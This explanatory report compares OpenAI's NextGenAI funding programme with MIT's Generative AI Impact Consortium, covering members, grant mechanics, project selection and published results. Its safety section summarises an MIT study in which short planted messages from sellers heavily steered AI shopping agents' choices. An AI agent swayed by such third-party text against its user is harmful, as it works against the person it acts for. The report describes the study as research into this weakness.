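# OpenAI's NextGenAI and the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium: how the two programmes relate

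## What are NextGenAI and the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium?

NextGenAI and the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium (MGAIC) are separate programmes, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) take part in both. Through NextGenAI, OpenAI gives money and computing tools to 15 institutions, including MIT. MIT runs MGAIC, a research programme, with money from several companies, including OpenAI.

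The two programmes are easy to confuse. MIT announced MGAIC on 3 February 2025, and OpenAI announced NextGenAI on 4 March. Both organisations used the word "consortium" and wrote about bringing universities and industry closer together, but neither mentioned the other's programme in its announcement.

### MGAIC at its launch

MIT (2025) introduced the consortium with six founding members: the chipmaker Analog Devices, The Coca-Cola Company, OpenAI, the Indian conglomerate Tata Group, the South Korean telecoms operator SK Telecom, and the holding company TWG Global. Founding members, the upper tier of membership, help set the consortium's direction and fund projects at MIT.

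OpenAI is the only frontier lab in the group, a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The other five joined mainly as users of the technology. Alan Lee, the chief technology officer of Analog Devices, said that the company could not hire a leading expert for every unusual problem and that membership would give it access to MIT's experts. SK Telecom hoped to become more competitive in AI agents, chips and data centres. Tata named ethics, data privacy and algorithmic bias as concerns, and wanted its companies to adopt AI faster. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global impact, spoke more generally of connecting AI research with the practical expertise of other industries.

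Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, framed three questions to guide the work:

- What can people and AI systems achieve together that neither could achieve alone?
- How do AI systems and human behaviour affect each other, and how can society gain the benefits while avoiding the risks?
- How can research that crosses disciplines lead to better and safer AI?

Almost any generative AI project would fit under one of these, so they give little idea of what the consortium would fund. MIT planned to narrow the field through workshops where faculty and companies would agree on priorities. It also planned to teach business leaders about generative AI. Vivek Farias, one of the consortium's two faculty co-directors, described MGAIC as "an open-source initiative" in which participants gain by sharing ideas. MIT did not publish a budget or membership fee with the announcement.

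### Where MGAIC came from

The consortium grew out of an MIT programme that had no company members. In July 2023 MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, and then provost, Cynthia Barnhart, invited researchers to propose "impact papers" on generative AI that would set out roadmaps, policy recommendations and calls for action. According to Community Jameel's *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*, a team of 19 faculty members chose 27 papers from across MIT's five schools and the College of Computing. The computer scientist Regina Barzilay worked with nine other researchers on one of them, about generative AI for chemicals and materials.

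The response was strong enough for MIT to issue a second call that autumn. In March 2024, Kornbluth told the MIT community that 16 more projects had won support, bringing the total to 43 (*AI Impact Papers*, Kornbluth, 2024). She released the first round as preprints the same day, before formal peer review, because the field was moving so fast.

Several of the people who ran that exercise went on to run MGAIC. Huttenlocher had co-chaired the review of the impact papers, and Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering, had advised on the design of the funding. MIT traces the consortium to the impact papers and to its Generative AI Week, a series of campus events. MGAIC brought in companies, which helped to pay for the research and to decide which problems mattered.

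### Who leads MGAIC and who belongs to it now

As dean of engineering and MIT's chief innovation and strategy officer, Chandrakasan led the consortium at its launch. Farias, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the computer scientist Tim Kraska were the faculty co-directors. Huttenlocher and Georgia Perakis, then interim dean of the Sloan School, co-chaired a group of deans that oversaw MIT's generative AI work. The Office of Innovation and Strategy leads the consortium and the College of Computing administers it, according to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*.

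Chandrakasan has since become provost, MIT's chief academic officer, and continued to lead the consortium in that role. McKinsey, the consulting firm, identified Chandrakasan as both provost and leader of MGAIC in an undated announcement from 2025. MIT News reported that Chandrakasan opened the consortium's first symposium as provost on 17 September 2025. The most recent evidence is a May 2026 job advertisement, MIT's *Assistant Director of Industry Engagements* (2026). The new assistant director would report to the two faculty co-directors, with a secondary line to the provost. This is consistent with Chandrakasan still being in charge, but the advertisement names nobody, so it does not show whether Kraska and Farias are still the co-directors.

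InterSystems, a data technology company that manages more than a billion health records, announced on 30 April 2025 that it had become the consortium's seventh founding member (InterSystems, 2025). It could join as a "founding" member almost three months after the launch because the term refers to a level of membership, not a date. Two of its executives joined the consortium's advisory board.

McKinsey joined later that year as a consulting adviser. It agreed to run training sessions for member companies, with visits to MIT and hands-on exercises. Farias also expected the firm to help shape the consortium's research priorities. McKinsey did not disclose whether it pays the consortium or the consortium pays it.

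McKinsey's announcement lists only the six original founding members, although InterSystems had already joined by then. InterSystems' release must be the earlier one, since it gives Chandrakasan's title as dean, while McKinsey's gives his later title, provost. McKinsey most likely copied an old list, as it also reused a quotation from Chandrakasan that MIT had published at the launch. The best-supported count is therefore seven founding members, including OpenAI, plus McKinsey as adviser. This count relies on documents from 2025, and no current list is available to confirm that all seven were still members in December 2026.

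The consortium was certainly still active in 2026. MIT advertised for an assistant director whose main task would be to bring in "significant revenue" from memberships, sponsorships and research collaborations, so it was looking for more companies in May. A month later, *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* (Daniel, 2026) covered a campus forum on AI and society, and MIT News tagged the story with the consortium's name, though that is a much weaker sign of activity than the job advertisement.

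### NextGenAI at its launch

In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI committed $50 million to what it called a first-of-its-kind consortium. It was to provide the money as research grants, compute funding and access to its models through its API (application programming interface), which lets other software use them.

OpenAI called the 15 participating institutions founding partners. Thirteen are universities or university systems: Caltech, the California State University system, Duke, Georgia, Harvard, Howard, MIT, Michigan, Mississippi, Ohio State, Oxford, Sciences Po in Paris, and Texas A&M. The other two are Boston Children's Hospital and the Boston Public Library. OpenAI also listed itself, so its list has 16 entries.

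The planned uses varied. Researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital wanted to help patients get a correct diagnosis sooner, especially for rare diseases. Duke proposed to identify the sciences in which AI could help most. Oxford's Bodleian Library was using OpenAI's API to transcribe rare texts, and Texas A&M was using the resources for an AI training programme.

OpenAI described MIT's part in one sentence, saying that students and faculty could use API access and funding for computing power to train and fine-tune their own models and build new applications. Training a model means setting its internal parameters from data, and fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a narrower set of examples.

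The sentence mentions API access and compute funding but not research grants, the third form of support. MIT may have received grants too, but OpenAI did not announce any. The sentence also names no project, department or field of research, whereas Harvard's entry describes a specific medical problem. OpenAI placed it under a heading about making the next generation fluent in AI, separate from the heading for research breakthroughs. This suggests that OpenAI was offering MIT general-purpose resources for students and faculty, with the choice of projects still open. Universities decide for themselves how to turn such resources into awards on campus.

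OpenAI did not publish MIT's share. If the $50 million were split equally among the 15 institutions, each would get about $3.3 million. That figure only gives a sense of scale, because nothing suggests that OpenAI divided the money equally among institutions as different as a public library and the whole California State University system.

### What the support consists of

The headline sum combines things that are worth different amounts to a researcher.

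**API credits** are prepaid use of a company's models. A researcher's program sends text or other data to a model on the company's servers and receives the output, and the company deducts a charge from the credit based on the amount of data processed. Credits suit a project such as the Bodleian's, in which a library has many pages to process with an existing model. They cannot pay for a research assistant or for a competitor's models. They may also cost the donor less than their face value, because the company sets the price of the service it is giving away. OpenAI did not disclose how much of the $50 million is cash and how much is credit.

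**Compute funding** is money for computing power, usually time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It matters most to researchers who want to build their own model, which OpenAI said people at MIT would be able to do. The University of Michigan can spend its compute funding with any provider under its agreement with OpenAI, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. Whether MIT can do the same is not public.

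**Seed grants** are small, short-term awards that let researchers start a project and find out whether it deserves more money. MIT funded the impact papers with seed grants, and MGAIC awarded 55 in its first round.

**Indirect costs** are the part of a grant that the university keeps for overheads such as buildings, libraries and administration. Universities set them as a percentage of the direct costs of the research. At a rate of 50%, for example, a project with $100,000 in direct costs needs $150,000 from its sponsor. If the sponsor has fixed the total at $100,000, only about $67,000 is left for the research. Credits contain no cash, so the calculation doesn't apply to them, but they don't help pay for overheads either. Neither MIT nor OpenAI gave a rate at launch.

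### One university with many companies, one company with many institutions

MIT recruits the companies for MGAIC, supplies the researchers and runs the administration. OpenAI is one of seven paying members, so it shares influence over the agenda with others, including a drinks company, a chipmaker and a telecoms operator. All the research follows MIT's rules.

OpenAI funds NextGenAI, selected the institutions and owns the models that the API credits give access to. Although OpenAI called it a consortium, its announcement describes no joint board, common research agenda or jointly managed fund. The University of Michigan describes its part as an agreement with OpenAI that includes joint research projects. NextGenAI therefore looks like a set of separate arrangements under a common name, though OpenAI has not published the agreements that would confirm this.

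MIT hosts MGAIC and can recruit other companies if one leaves. It is also one of 15 recipients in NextGenAI, but OpenAI decides whether that programme continues.

### NextGenAI since its launch

OpenAI set no end date for NextGenAI. In March 2025 it wrote that it would look for ways to expand the programme and share updates as its partners made progress. Web and news searches in December 2026 found no renewal, expansion or progress report from that year. The programme may still be running under the original agreements, or the money may be spent.

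OpenAI also supports academic work through other programmes that are easy to mistake for NextGenAI. ChatGPT Edu, which dates from May 2024, gives whole universities access to ChatGPT. A newer programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, began as a pilot in July 2026. OpenAI announced its expansion to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November 2026. Each award gives a researcher and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus, a subscription version of the chatbot. Researchers apply individually, and OpenAI makes the awards in order of application.

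## How does NextGenAI money reach researchers, and who chooses the projects?

OpenAI arranges NextGenAI support with each institution, which then passes it on to its own researchers, usually through a campus call for proposals. OpenAI has not published a common application process for the programme.

The terms vary by university. At Michigan, OpenAI had a say in which projects won. At Texas A&M and Duke, university committees chose the projects, but each programme was limited to one theme. Georgia adds OpenAI API credits to grants it funds itself. At Harvard, the support went to named initiatives and medical research.

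### Michigan: a joint decision with OpenAI

The University of Michigan's arrangement is the best documented. The university receives API credits, compute funding and research grants, and its agreement provides for joint research projects with OpenAI. The computer scientist Michael Wellman leads the partnership for the university.

In spring 2025 Michigan invited faculty at its Ann Arbor campus to propose 12-month projects in any area of AI, including its effects on society. Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, has a copy of the call. Searches in December 2026 did not find the original on a Michigan site, so the details below depend on that copy. The call sets limits of $50,000 for a small project and $100,000 for a medium one, but the website's summary gives an award of $150,000 per project, possibly because it added the two limits together.

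Michigan planned to choose the projects in four steps:

1. Faculty members would send in brief proposals by 24 April 2025, with no more than one per person.
2. A committee of Michigan faculty and staff would review them and draw up a shortlist.
3. The committee would discuss the shortlist with OpenAI's representatives and, if necessary, ask the applicants for more information.
4. OpenAI and the committee would decide together which projects to fund.

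Under this procedure, OpenAI could not select a proposal that the committee had rejected. It could presumably block one on the shortlist, since the final decision was joint. The call has no rule for settling a disagreement.

The criteria also gave OpenAI some indirect influence. Reviewers were to consider a project's likely impact, its novelty, its chances of showing progress within the year, and how well it used the collaboration with OpenAI, including access to the company's most advanced models. A project that relied on a competitor's models, or on small models run on the university's own machines, would be at a disadvantage on the last criterion. But Michigan also wanted a broad mix of topics and approaches.

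### Texas A&M and Duke: university committees and a set theme

Texas A&M chose generative AI literacy as its theme when it joined NextGenAI. Its Institute of Data Science would lead a Generative AI Literacy Initiative with the College of Engineering, according to the institute's *Texas A&M University Joins OpenAI's NexGenAI Consortium, Expanding AI Research and Education* (2025). The initiative later opened a grant programme called GAIRE, and the institute's *Generative AI Research for Education (GAIRE)* (2025) sets out its rules.

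A committee set up by the institute's director reviewed the proposals, and OpenAI had no stated role in the decision. However, researchers may use the credits only for work related to generative AI literacy. A chemist who wanted to search for new materials with OpenAI's models would not qualify, but one who wanted to teach students how to do so might.

The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science's *GAIRE Program Award Recipients* (2026) lists ten winning teams. One is building an AI tutor for food science laboratories, another is studying an AI literacy course for veterinary students, and a third is using augmented reality to simulate cyberattacks.

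Duke's theme is metascience, the study of how science works. Deep Tech, a programme at Duke's public policy school, asked for proposals on how AI could speed up discovery. Three of its staff and a faculty advisory committee chose four proposals, according to Deep Tech. None of the named selectors represented OpenAI.

Even so, OpenAI had close ties to the programme. Duke University's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI* (2025) named David Hoffman, one of the selectors, and Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke professor who was also OpenAI's chief economist, as leaders of Deep Tech. Chatterji and two other OpenAI staff members met faculty on the day the call opened, and some faculty described ideas they were thinking of submitting (Hong and Gross, *Duke and OpenAI Launch AI for Metascience Initiative with Campus Events*, 2025). Applicants could therefore learn what interested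 the company before they wrote their proposals.

Later that day Chan Park, who headed OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, discussed NextGenAI at a separate event with Hoffman. Hong and Gross described NextGenAI as a group of universities that each focus on a different scientific domain. That description fits Duke, but Michigan accepted proposals from every area of AI. Neither Duke nor Texas A&M has said whether the university or OpenAI first suggested its theme.

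### Georgia and Mississippi: competitions run by campus centres

The University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence already ran a seed-grant programme. In the second round, eight projects won a total of $276,250. The university's own offices and one of its colleges provided the money, while NextGenAI supplied access to OpenAI's models, according to the University of Georgia's *UGA awards seed grants to propel interdisciplinary AI research*. An interdisciplinary committee helped select the winners, according to the institute's *Second Seed Grant Program Awards*. Of the arrangements with published details, this one gives OpenAI the smallest role, because the university set the themes and funded the grants.

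The University of Mississippi put its National Center for Narrative Intelligence in charge. The centre was to work with campus institutes for ethics and data science to hold a competition for the university's researchers, according to the university's *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research*. The university promised a call for applications in the spring of 2025. A later search found no list of winners.

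Ohio State has published less. The Lantern, its student newspaper, covered the launch using OpenAI's statements and did not report how much money the campus would receive. A search turned up no call for proposals there.

### Oxford: grants for work with OpenAI

The NextGenAI support Oxford receives is part of a five-year collaboration that also includes ChatGPT licences and library digitisation, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*. Researchers there can get the money in two ways.

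The first is a research grant for people already working on a project with OpenAI. The steering group of the University of Oxford's AI and Machine Learning Competency Centre allocates these grants, according to the university's *What the OpenAI collaboration means for you*. Oxford therefore controls the awards, but OpenAI can affect who is eligible by choosing whether to collaborate.

The second is a single £1 million research programme on the effects of generative AI, for which OpenAI and the Oxford Martin School, which funds research on global problems, each pay half. The University of Oxford (2025) announced the plan in September, and the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School funding call* gave researchers until 19 January 2026 to express interest. In the school's regular funding round, its management committee shortlists proposals, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Opportunities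 for research funding*. Whether OpenAI has a vote in the jointly funded programme is not public, and no winner had been publicly identified by December 2026.

### Harvard: named initiatives

OpenAI approached Harvard about strengthening an existing relationship through NextGenAI, John Shaw, the university's vice provost for research, told the student newspaper. Chen and Im report in *OpenAI Donates $50 Million for AI Use in Research at Harvard* that the support was for the Institutional Data Initiative at the law school, the Harvard Data Science Initiative and research projects at the medical school.

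One grant went to Catherine Brownstein, who studies the genetic causes of rare diseases at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital. Brownstein was working with an OpenAI engineer on diagnosis, so in this case the company supplied expertise as well as funding.

Individual researchers at Harvard could apply too, and their applications were reviewed case by case. Chen and Im did not report whether Harvard or OpenAI reviewed them. Shaw hoped the benefits would eventually spread across the university.

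### How much reaches a project

The awards with published figures range from a few thousand dollars to £1 million.

| Institution | Cash | API credits | Who chooses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2025 | Up to $50,000 or $100,000 per project | According to need | University committee and OpenAI | Granted AI |
| Texas A&M, 2025 | Up to $2,000 per project | $5,000 per project | University committee | Texas A&M Institute of Data Science |
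| Mississippi, 2025 | $50,000 for the whole competition | Not published | Campus centre | University of Mississippi |
| Oxford Martin School, 2026 | £1 million for one programme, half from OpenAI | Included, amount not published | Not published | Oxford Faculty of Law |
| Duke, 2025 | Not published | Not published | Duke staff and faculty | Deep Tech at Duke |

Michigan expected to fund five small projects and two medium ones in its first round. At the maximum award, that comes to:

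5 × $50,000 + 2 × $100,000 = $450,000

Not all of this money pays for research, because Michigan's limits include indirect costs at 56%. If that rate applies to all of a project's direct costs, a $100,000 award leaves about $64,000 for research ($100,000 ÷ 1.56), and the university keeps the other $36,000 for overheads. A $50,000 award leaves about $32,000 for research, and the whole round leaves about $288,000.

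Compute funding and API credits come on top of these grants, so $450,000 is not Michigan's full share of NextGenAI. The university has not published the value of the compute funding and credits. Drepaul reports in *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education* that the university called this the first stage, and that Wellman hoped for further rounds if the collaboration went well.

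Texas A&M's ten awards total at most $70,000, with $50,000 in credits and $20,000 in cash. The data science institute provides the cash, and its documents do not show whether that money came from OpenAI. Only the credits can therefore be traced to the company.

The entire competition at Mississippi was worth no more than one small project at Michigan. Mississippi's share was far below the average of about $3.3 million, unless it also received a very large amount in credits or compute funding.

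In the same round, Georgia offered each project up to $30,000 from its AI institute and up to $1,000 in optional credits (UGA Institute for AI's *Second Interdisciplinary Research Seed Grants Program*). If all eight winners took the maximum, the credits totalled $8,000, less than 3% of the combined value. The institute raised the credit limit to $2,000 for the round that opened in autumn 2026 (UGA Institute for AI's *Third Interdisciplinary Research Seed Grants Program*). That call did not mention NextGenAI, so the higher limit is only weak evidence that OpenAI's programme was still supplying Georgia.

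### How credits differ from cash

A credit can cost OpenAI much less than the same amount of cash, because OpenAI sets its own prices. Suppose, for illustration, that it spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges. A $5,000 credit would then cost the company $2,000, and any part the researcher never used would cost it nothing. Texas A&M gives its researchers one year to use their credits. The saving is smaller when OpenAI is short of computing capacity, because a researcher's requests may displace a paying customer's.

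The value of a credit to a researcher depends on what the project needs. Researchers normally pay to use OpenAI's most capable models, as Jauregui-Volpe pointed out in *OpenAI Partners with AAU Members and Other Research Institutions*. Someone who had planned to spend $5,000 on them can use all of that money elsewhere, but someone who needs a research assistant gains very little.

Cash is more flexible than credits. Wellman told Drepaul that at Michigan it can cover all kinds of research expenses, including support for students. The form of funding also affects which studies are practical. One Texas A&M team plans to test how well generative AI tools find research papers in geographic information science. It can use its credits to test OpenAI's models, but would need other money to test a competitor's.

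One advantage of credits is that $5,000 in credits buys $5,000 worth of model use, whereas $5,000 in cash would leave about $3,200 for research after overheads at Michigan's rate.

Compute funding falls between the two. Michigan can buy computing power from any provider, so its researchers are not tied to OpenAI's models, but they cannot spend the money on salaries. Despite the similar name, Harvard's "compute credits", which Chen and Im described as usable on OpenAI's platform, are much closer to API credits than to Michigan's compute funding.

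### What happens to research data

Texas A&M has published the clearest terms for the data that researchers send to OpenAI's models. Its agreement prohibits OpenAI from training its models on project data, according to the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science.

The university also bars researchers from sending data covered by the main US privacy laws for student records and health information, though they can use internal university data. This is a significant restriction for a programme about education, since a team building an AI tutor, for example, cannot give the model students' protected academic records. Projects that involve human subjects need ethics approval before they receive any credits or money.

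Enterprise agreements cover Oxford's central OpenAI account, making it safer for confidential data than accounts researchers open themselves, according to *API Access* by the university's AI Competency Centre. The centre offered only $50 of free use over six months, after which projects had to pay. The page, which is no longer maintained, does not connect this offer with NextGenAI.

Neither set of rules necessarily applies elsewhere. For instance, the rare-disease research at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital involves patient information, and Chen and Im did not report the terms that protect it.

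### Results so far

Few results are public. A week after NextGenAI began, Brownstein said that the rare-disease work had produced possible diagnoses for a handful of people who previously had none. The findings were preliminary. Both institutions had already worked with OpenAI, so most of that progress probably came before the new funding.

Duke had a clear plan for producing evidence from its projects. One team is developing Consilience, a voice-based AI system that helps researchers from different fields understand each other, and planned to test it in a randomised controlled trial with graduate students at a hackathon. Deep Tech at Duke promised to make all findings from the four projects public, but it made that promise before the work was done.

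At Oxford, the Bodleian Library's pilot was to digitise 3,500 dissertations dating from 1498 to 1884. According to Oxford's *FAQs on GenAI tools*, the university also intended to publish the findings of an initial pilot in its research repository.

More results may appear soon. Michigan's first projects were due to start in autumn 2025 and last 12 months, so they should now be finished, but searches found no list of them. Texas A&M planned to announce its awards by 19 December 2025 and gave teams one year to use them. Each team must then submit a one-page report on what it achieved, and the institute will help publish teaching materials and other outputs.

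## How do the two programmes overlap at MIT?

At least one MIT study used MGAIC funding together with credits from OpenAI, but there is no public evidence of a formal link between the two programmes. MGAIC has described its first round of awards in some detail, but no public document shows how MIT distributes its NextGenAI support.

### How MGAIC chooses projects

Soon after its launch, MGAIC invited researchers across MIT to propose projects on high-impact uses of generative AI. Nearly 250 faculty members from all five schools and the College of Computing sent in 180 proposals, according to MIT EECS. The consortium selected 55 of them for seed grants, and its founding members were to fund several more.

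A proposal could therefore succeed either by winning a seed grant from the consortium or by attracting a company to pay for it. The second route gives a founding member direct influence over which research goes ahead. Chandrakasan said that deans from across MIT had helped to shape and run the consortium, but MIT EECS did not report who selected the proposals for seed grants, what criteria they used or whether companies had a vote. Michigan, by contrast, stated in its call that OpenAI would take part in the final decision.

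More than 30 of the recipients presented their projects in five-minute talks on 13 May 2025. One team proposed better AI tutors for young children learning to read. Another was developing "jam_bots", AI agents that improvise with human musicians in live concerts, and a third wanted a standard way to compare cities' climate policies.

### Why MIT has published two totals

MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium* reports that 36 of the 180 proposals received seed funding, a success rate of 20%. MIT EECS's figure of 55 would make the rate 31%.

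Company-funded projects do not explain the difference, because MIT EECS counted them in addition to the 55, and they may make it larger. One of the Media Lab's seed-funded teams, Pattie Maes and Manuel Cherep, proposed to study how AI agents' choices differ from people's. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), an MIT paper on the same subject, acknowledges funding from SK Telecom "with" MGAIC. If the paper came from that project, as seems likely, the Media Lab's 36 awards include at least one that SK Telecom, a founding member, paid for. The comparable total from MIT EECS would then be 55 plus several more.

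Alternatively, MIT may assign each company's contribution to particular seed grants, in which case the two kinds of award overlap. The consortium may also have added awards between the two counts, but the Media Lab's undated page mentions a conference presentation in May, so the page probably does not predate the kickoff event by much.

None of these explanations is conclusive. The figure of 55 is better supported because it comes from a report on the consortium's own event and separates seed grants from company-funded projects.

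### What MGAIC publishes

MGAIC has two tiers of company membership and commits to releasing all its results openly. These terms come from a library-proxy copy of an MIT page, so MIT may have changed them since. Under the commitment to openness, OpenAI could pay for a project but could not keep the results from its competitors. It could still benefit from early contact with the researchers and a say in the choice of topics.

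The consortium's website is less specific about openness. According to a copy of the consortium's *Making MGAIC*, the group promotes open-source tools, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The copy is not on an MIT address, but one of the two projects it describes, an AI calculus tutor for high schools, also appears on the Media Lab's list.

Some work has reached the public. The team that SK Telecom supported released its software for testing AI agents and invited other researchers to extend it. Daniel reported that a pianist demonstrated the jam_bot system at MIT's 2026 AI and Society Forum, which MGAIC helped to present. These two examples do not show whether all the funded teams have released their results.

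### The programmes side by side

| | MGAIC | NextGenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | MIT | OpenAI, with each institution managing its own part |
| Who pays | Member companies, including OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What it gives | Seed grants, plus projects funded by founding members | Research grants, compute funding and API credits; OpenAI announced only the last two for MIT |
| Who selects | Reviewers of seed grants not published; founding members fund some projects | OpenAI chose the institutions; project selection varies by campus and is unpublished for MIT |
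| What must be published | All results, according to the copied membership terms | OpenAI announced no requirement for the whole programme |
| What is undisclosed | Total budget, membership fees, size of grants, OpenAI's payment | MIT's share, the split between cash and credits, the end date |

The programmes could complement each other. For example, an MGAIC grant might pay for a graduate student, and NextGenAI credits for the student's use of OpenAI's models. Neither programme has published a rule against combining them.

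### Is there a formal link?

The two programmes could be formally linked by an MGAIC call that offered NextGenAI credits, for example, or by an agreement that counted OpenAI's membership fee towards the $50 million. Limited searches of the web and research papers in December 2026 found no MIT page, call for proposals or paper that named both programmes. They also found no MIT call distributing NextGenAI credits, and no project that OpenAI was known to have funded through MGAIC.

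These searches found nothing, but a link could still exist. MIT could have advertised the credits on internal pages, and contracts between companies and universities are often confidential. OpenAI's NextGenAI announcement does not mention MGAIC, but it has only one sentence about MIT, so the omission is only weak evidence that the company saw the two as separate.

The closest thing to a connection is in the acknowledgements of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Besides the money from SK Telecom and MGAIC, the team received API credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ten of the 17 models it tested were OpenAI's. OpenAI and MGAIC therefore both supported this MIT project, but the paper does not name NextGenAI as the source of the credits. Anthropic and Google, which are not founding members of MGAIC, gave the same kind of help.

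*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how widely scientists use large AI models, poses the same problem. Its authors thank "OpenAI Research Credits" and MIT's undergraduate research programme for support. They name Microsoft, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures as the main funders, and their funding statement mentions neither NextGenAI nor MGAIC.

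OpenAI also gives researchers credits through a programme open to applicants from any academic institution. It offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for studies of responsible AI deployment, risk reduction and effects on society, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Either paper could plausibly have qualified. An acknowledgement of OpenAI credits therefore does not show that they came from NextGenAI, even when the researchers work at one of its founding partners.

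OpenAI's support can also reach MIT through other organisations, so not every OpenAI-supported project there is part of NextGenAI or MGAIC. Project Iceberg, led by the Media Lab doctoral student Ayush Chopra, won $250,000 and six months of technical collaboration with OpenAI engineers, according to New India Abroad's *Ayush Chopra-led MIT project wins GitLab grant*. The award came from a GitLab Foundation fund that OpenAI supports together with the Ballmer Group and the Annie E. Casey Foundation.

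### What OpenAI pays

Neither MIT's share of NextGenAI's $50 million nor OpenAI's payment to MGAIC has been published. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million, but that figure is not an estimate of what MIT received.

The known awards suggest the shares were unequal. Michigan's first round of grants was worth up to nine times as much as Mississippi's whole competition, not counting credits or compute funding. The institutions also receive different kinds of support. Harvard's package includes research grants, according to The Harvard Crimson, but OpenAI did not announce any for MIT.

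Even if MIT's share were exactly $3.3 million, its significance would depend on how much of it was credits and how long it had to last. Over one year, it would fund a large research programme, but over five years it would come to $660,000 a year. The public documents show only that MIT's share must have been less than $50 million, because other institutions also received support.

OpenAI's contribution to MGAIC is even harder to estimate, because MIT has not published the membership fee. Founding members can also fund individual projects, so OpenAI's total contribution might exceed the fee. OpenAI may pay MIT more through MGAIC than through NextGenAI, or much less.

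### How much of the work concerns AI safety?

Some projects in each programme concern AI safety, but their share of the money can't be calculated because neither programme has published a complete list of projects with amounts.

MGAIC makes safety an explicit aim. Its website lists safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, among the areas in which MIT researchers are working. The clearest example is *AI Models for Improving Human Agency*, a project by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Jacob Andreas and Asuman Ozdaglar. According to the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, it has three parts:

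- a theory of what makes collaboration between people and AI effective
- training methods that make AI systems more transparent, specific and predictable
- an evaluation of how AI affects human decisions.

The project deals with a risk that can arise even when a model works as designed. A person who relies on an AI system may make worse decisions or lose control over their decisions, for example because the system gives no clear reasons for its advice. The website describes the plan but gives no results.

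The study supported by SK Telecom measured how easily other people can influence an AI agent acting on a user's behalf, which is a related problem. The researchers gave 17 models a series of choices between two products. They varied the price, customer rating and order of the products, and sometimes added a short message such as a claim that one was a best seller. They then gave human participants the same kind of choice.

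The AI agents reacted much more strongly than the people. A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models between 30 and 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect on people was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When the products had the same price and rating, the added messages typically shifted the models' choices by 10 to 60 points, so a seller could steer an agent with a few well-chosen words.

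When the user's profile expressed a preference for ignoring such messages, their effect almost disappeared. The experiment covered only choices between two products and used models from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks or to current models.

At MGAIC's symposium in September 2025, MIT faculty presented work on AI systems with less bias and fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (MIT's *What does the future hold for generative AI?* (2025)). The article does not name the consortium as the funder of this work. In a keynote, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that engineers would build future AI systems so that they could not escape their guardrails. This was his personal view, not a finding from the consortium's research.

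The accounts from MIT EECS, the Media Lab and the consortium name seven MGAIC projects. Two of them, on human agency and on the choices of AI agents, clearly relate to safety. The others concern reading, calculus, music, climate policy and touch sensors for robots. MIT chose these examples for publicity, so the proportion related to safety may not be representative of the whole programme. None of the seven descriptions mentions dangerous capabilities or the loss of human control over advanced AI.

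NextGenAI's launch announcement contains less about safety. OpenAI mentioned alignment once, in connection with medical decisions at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, and said Texas A&M would promote responsible use of AI. The sentence about MIT mentions neither. MIT researchers could still use the support for safety research, since training or fine-tuning a model is a common way to study how unwanted behaviour arises.

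### How much does MIT depend on OpenAI's credits?

MIT researchers can use AI models without support from either programme. The university's own service, Parley, offers models from several companies. In July 2026 MIT opened Parley's API to all faculty, staff, postdoctoral researchers and students, which lets them connect their own software to the models without opening a separate account with each company (LoDuca, 2026, *Parley API now available to the MIT community*). Parley also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

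Faculty, staff, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students receive $30 in free API credits each month. Faculty and staff can buy more and charge them to an MIT account, and a research project can have its own account. LoDuca did not mention NextGenAI or explain who pays for the free credits.

Parley makes it easier to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models, which OpenAI credits cannot pay for. But Parley's free allowance would cover little of a large experiment. The $5,000 in credits that Texas A&M gives each winning team equals almost 14 years of that allowance. NextGenAI credits could therefore still help an MIT team that needs to make many requests and has no other money for them.

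Researchers who want to train their own models also need computing power, and MIT has other sources for it. Twice a year its Office of Research Computing and Data awards projects up to 32 GPUs, the chips most often used to train AI models, for one to three months. The awards include support for a graduate student, according to MIT ORCD. The office has also arranged for researchers to rent GPUs from the cloud company Lambda Labs at a subsidised $1 an hour each. At that price, 32 GPUs running continuously for 90 days would cost about $69,000 (32 × 24 × 90 × $1). OpenAI's compute funding adds to these resources, but the amount depends on a share that neither OpenAI nor MIT has published.

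## How do AI companies fund university research, and does the money affect it?

AI companies give academics money, data, staff time and access to models. Studies have found that academics' ties to technology companies are common and are associated with differences in research topics and citations. They have not shown that the money changes the results of AI research. The largest count of company-funded AI papers ends in 2022, before NextGenAI existed.

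### What companies offer

The smallest awards are credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000, and the *Researcher Access Program application* particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with little funding from their institutions to apply. Its suggested topics include ways to misuse the API, so applicants can propose to study weaknesses in OpenAI's products. Anthropic and Google also give researchers credits, and both gave them to the MIT team that tested AI agents.

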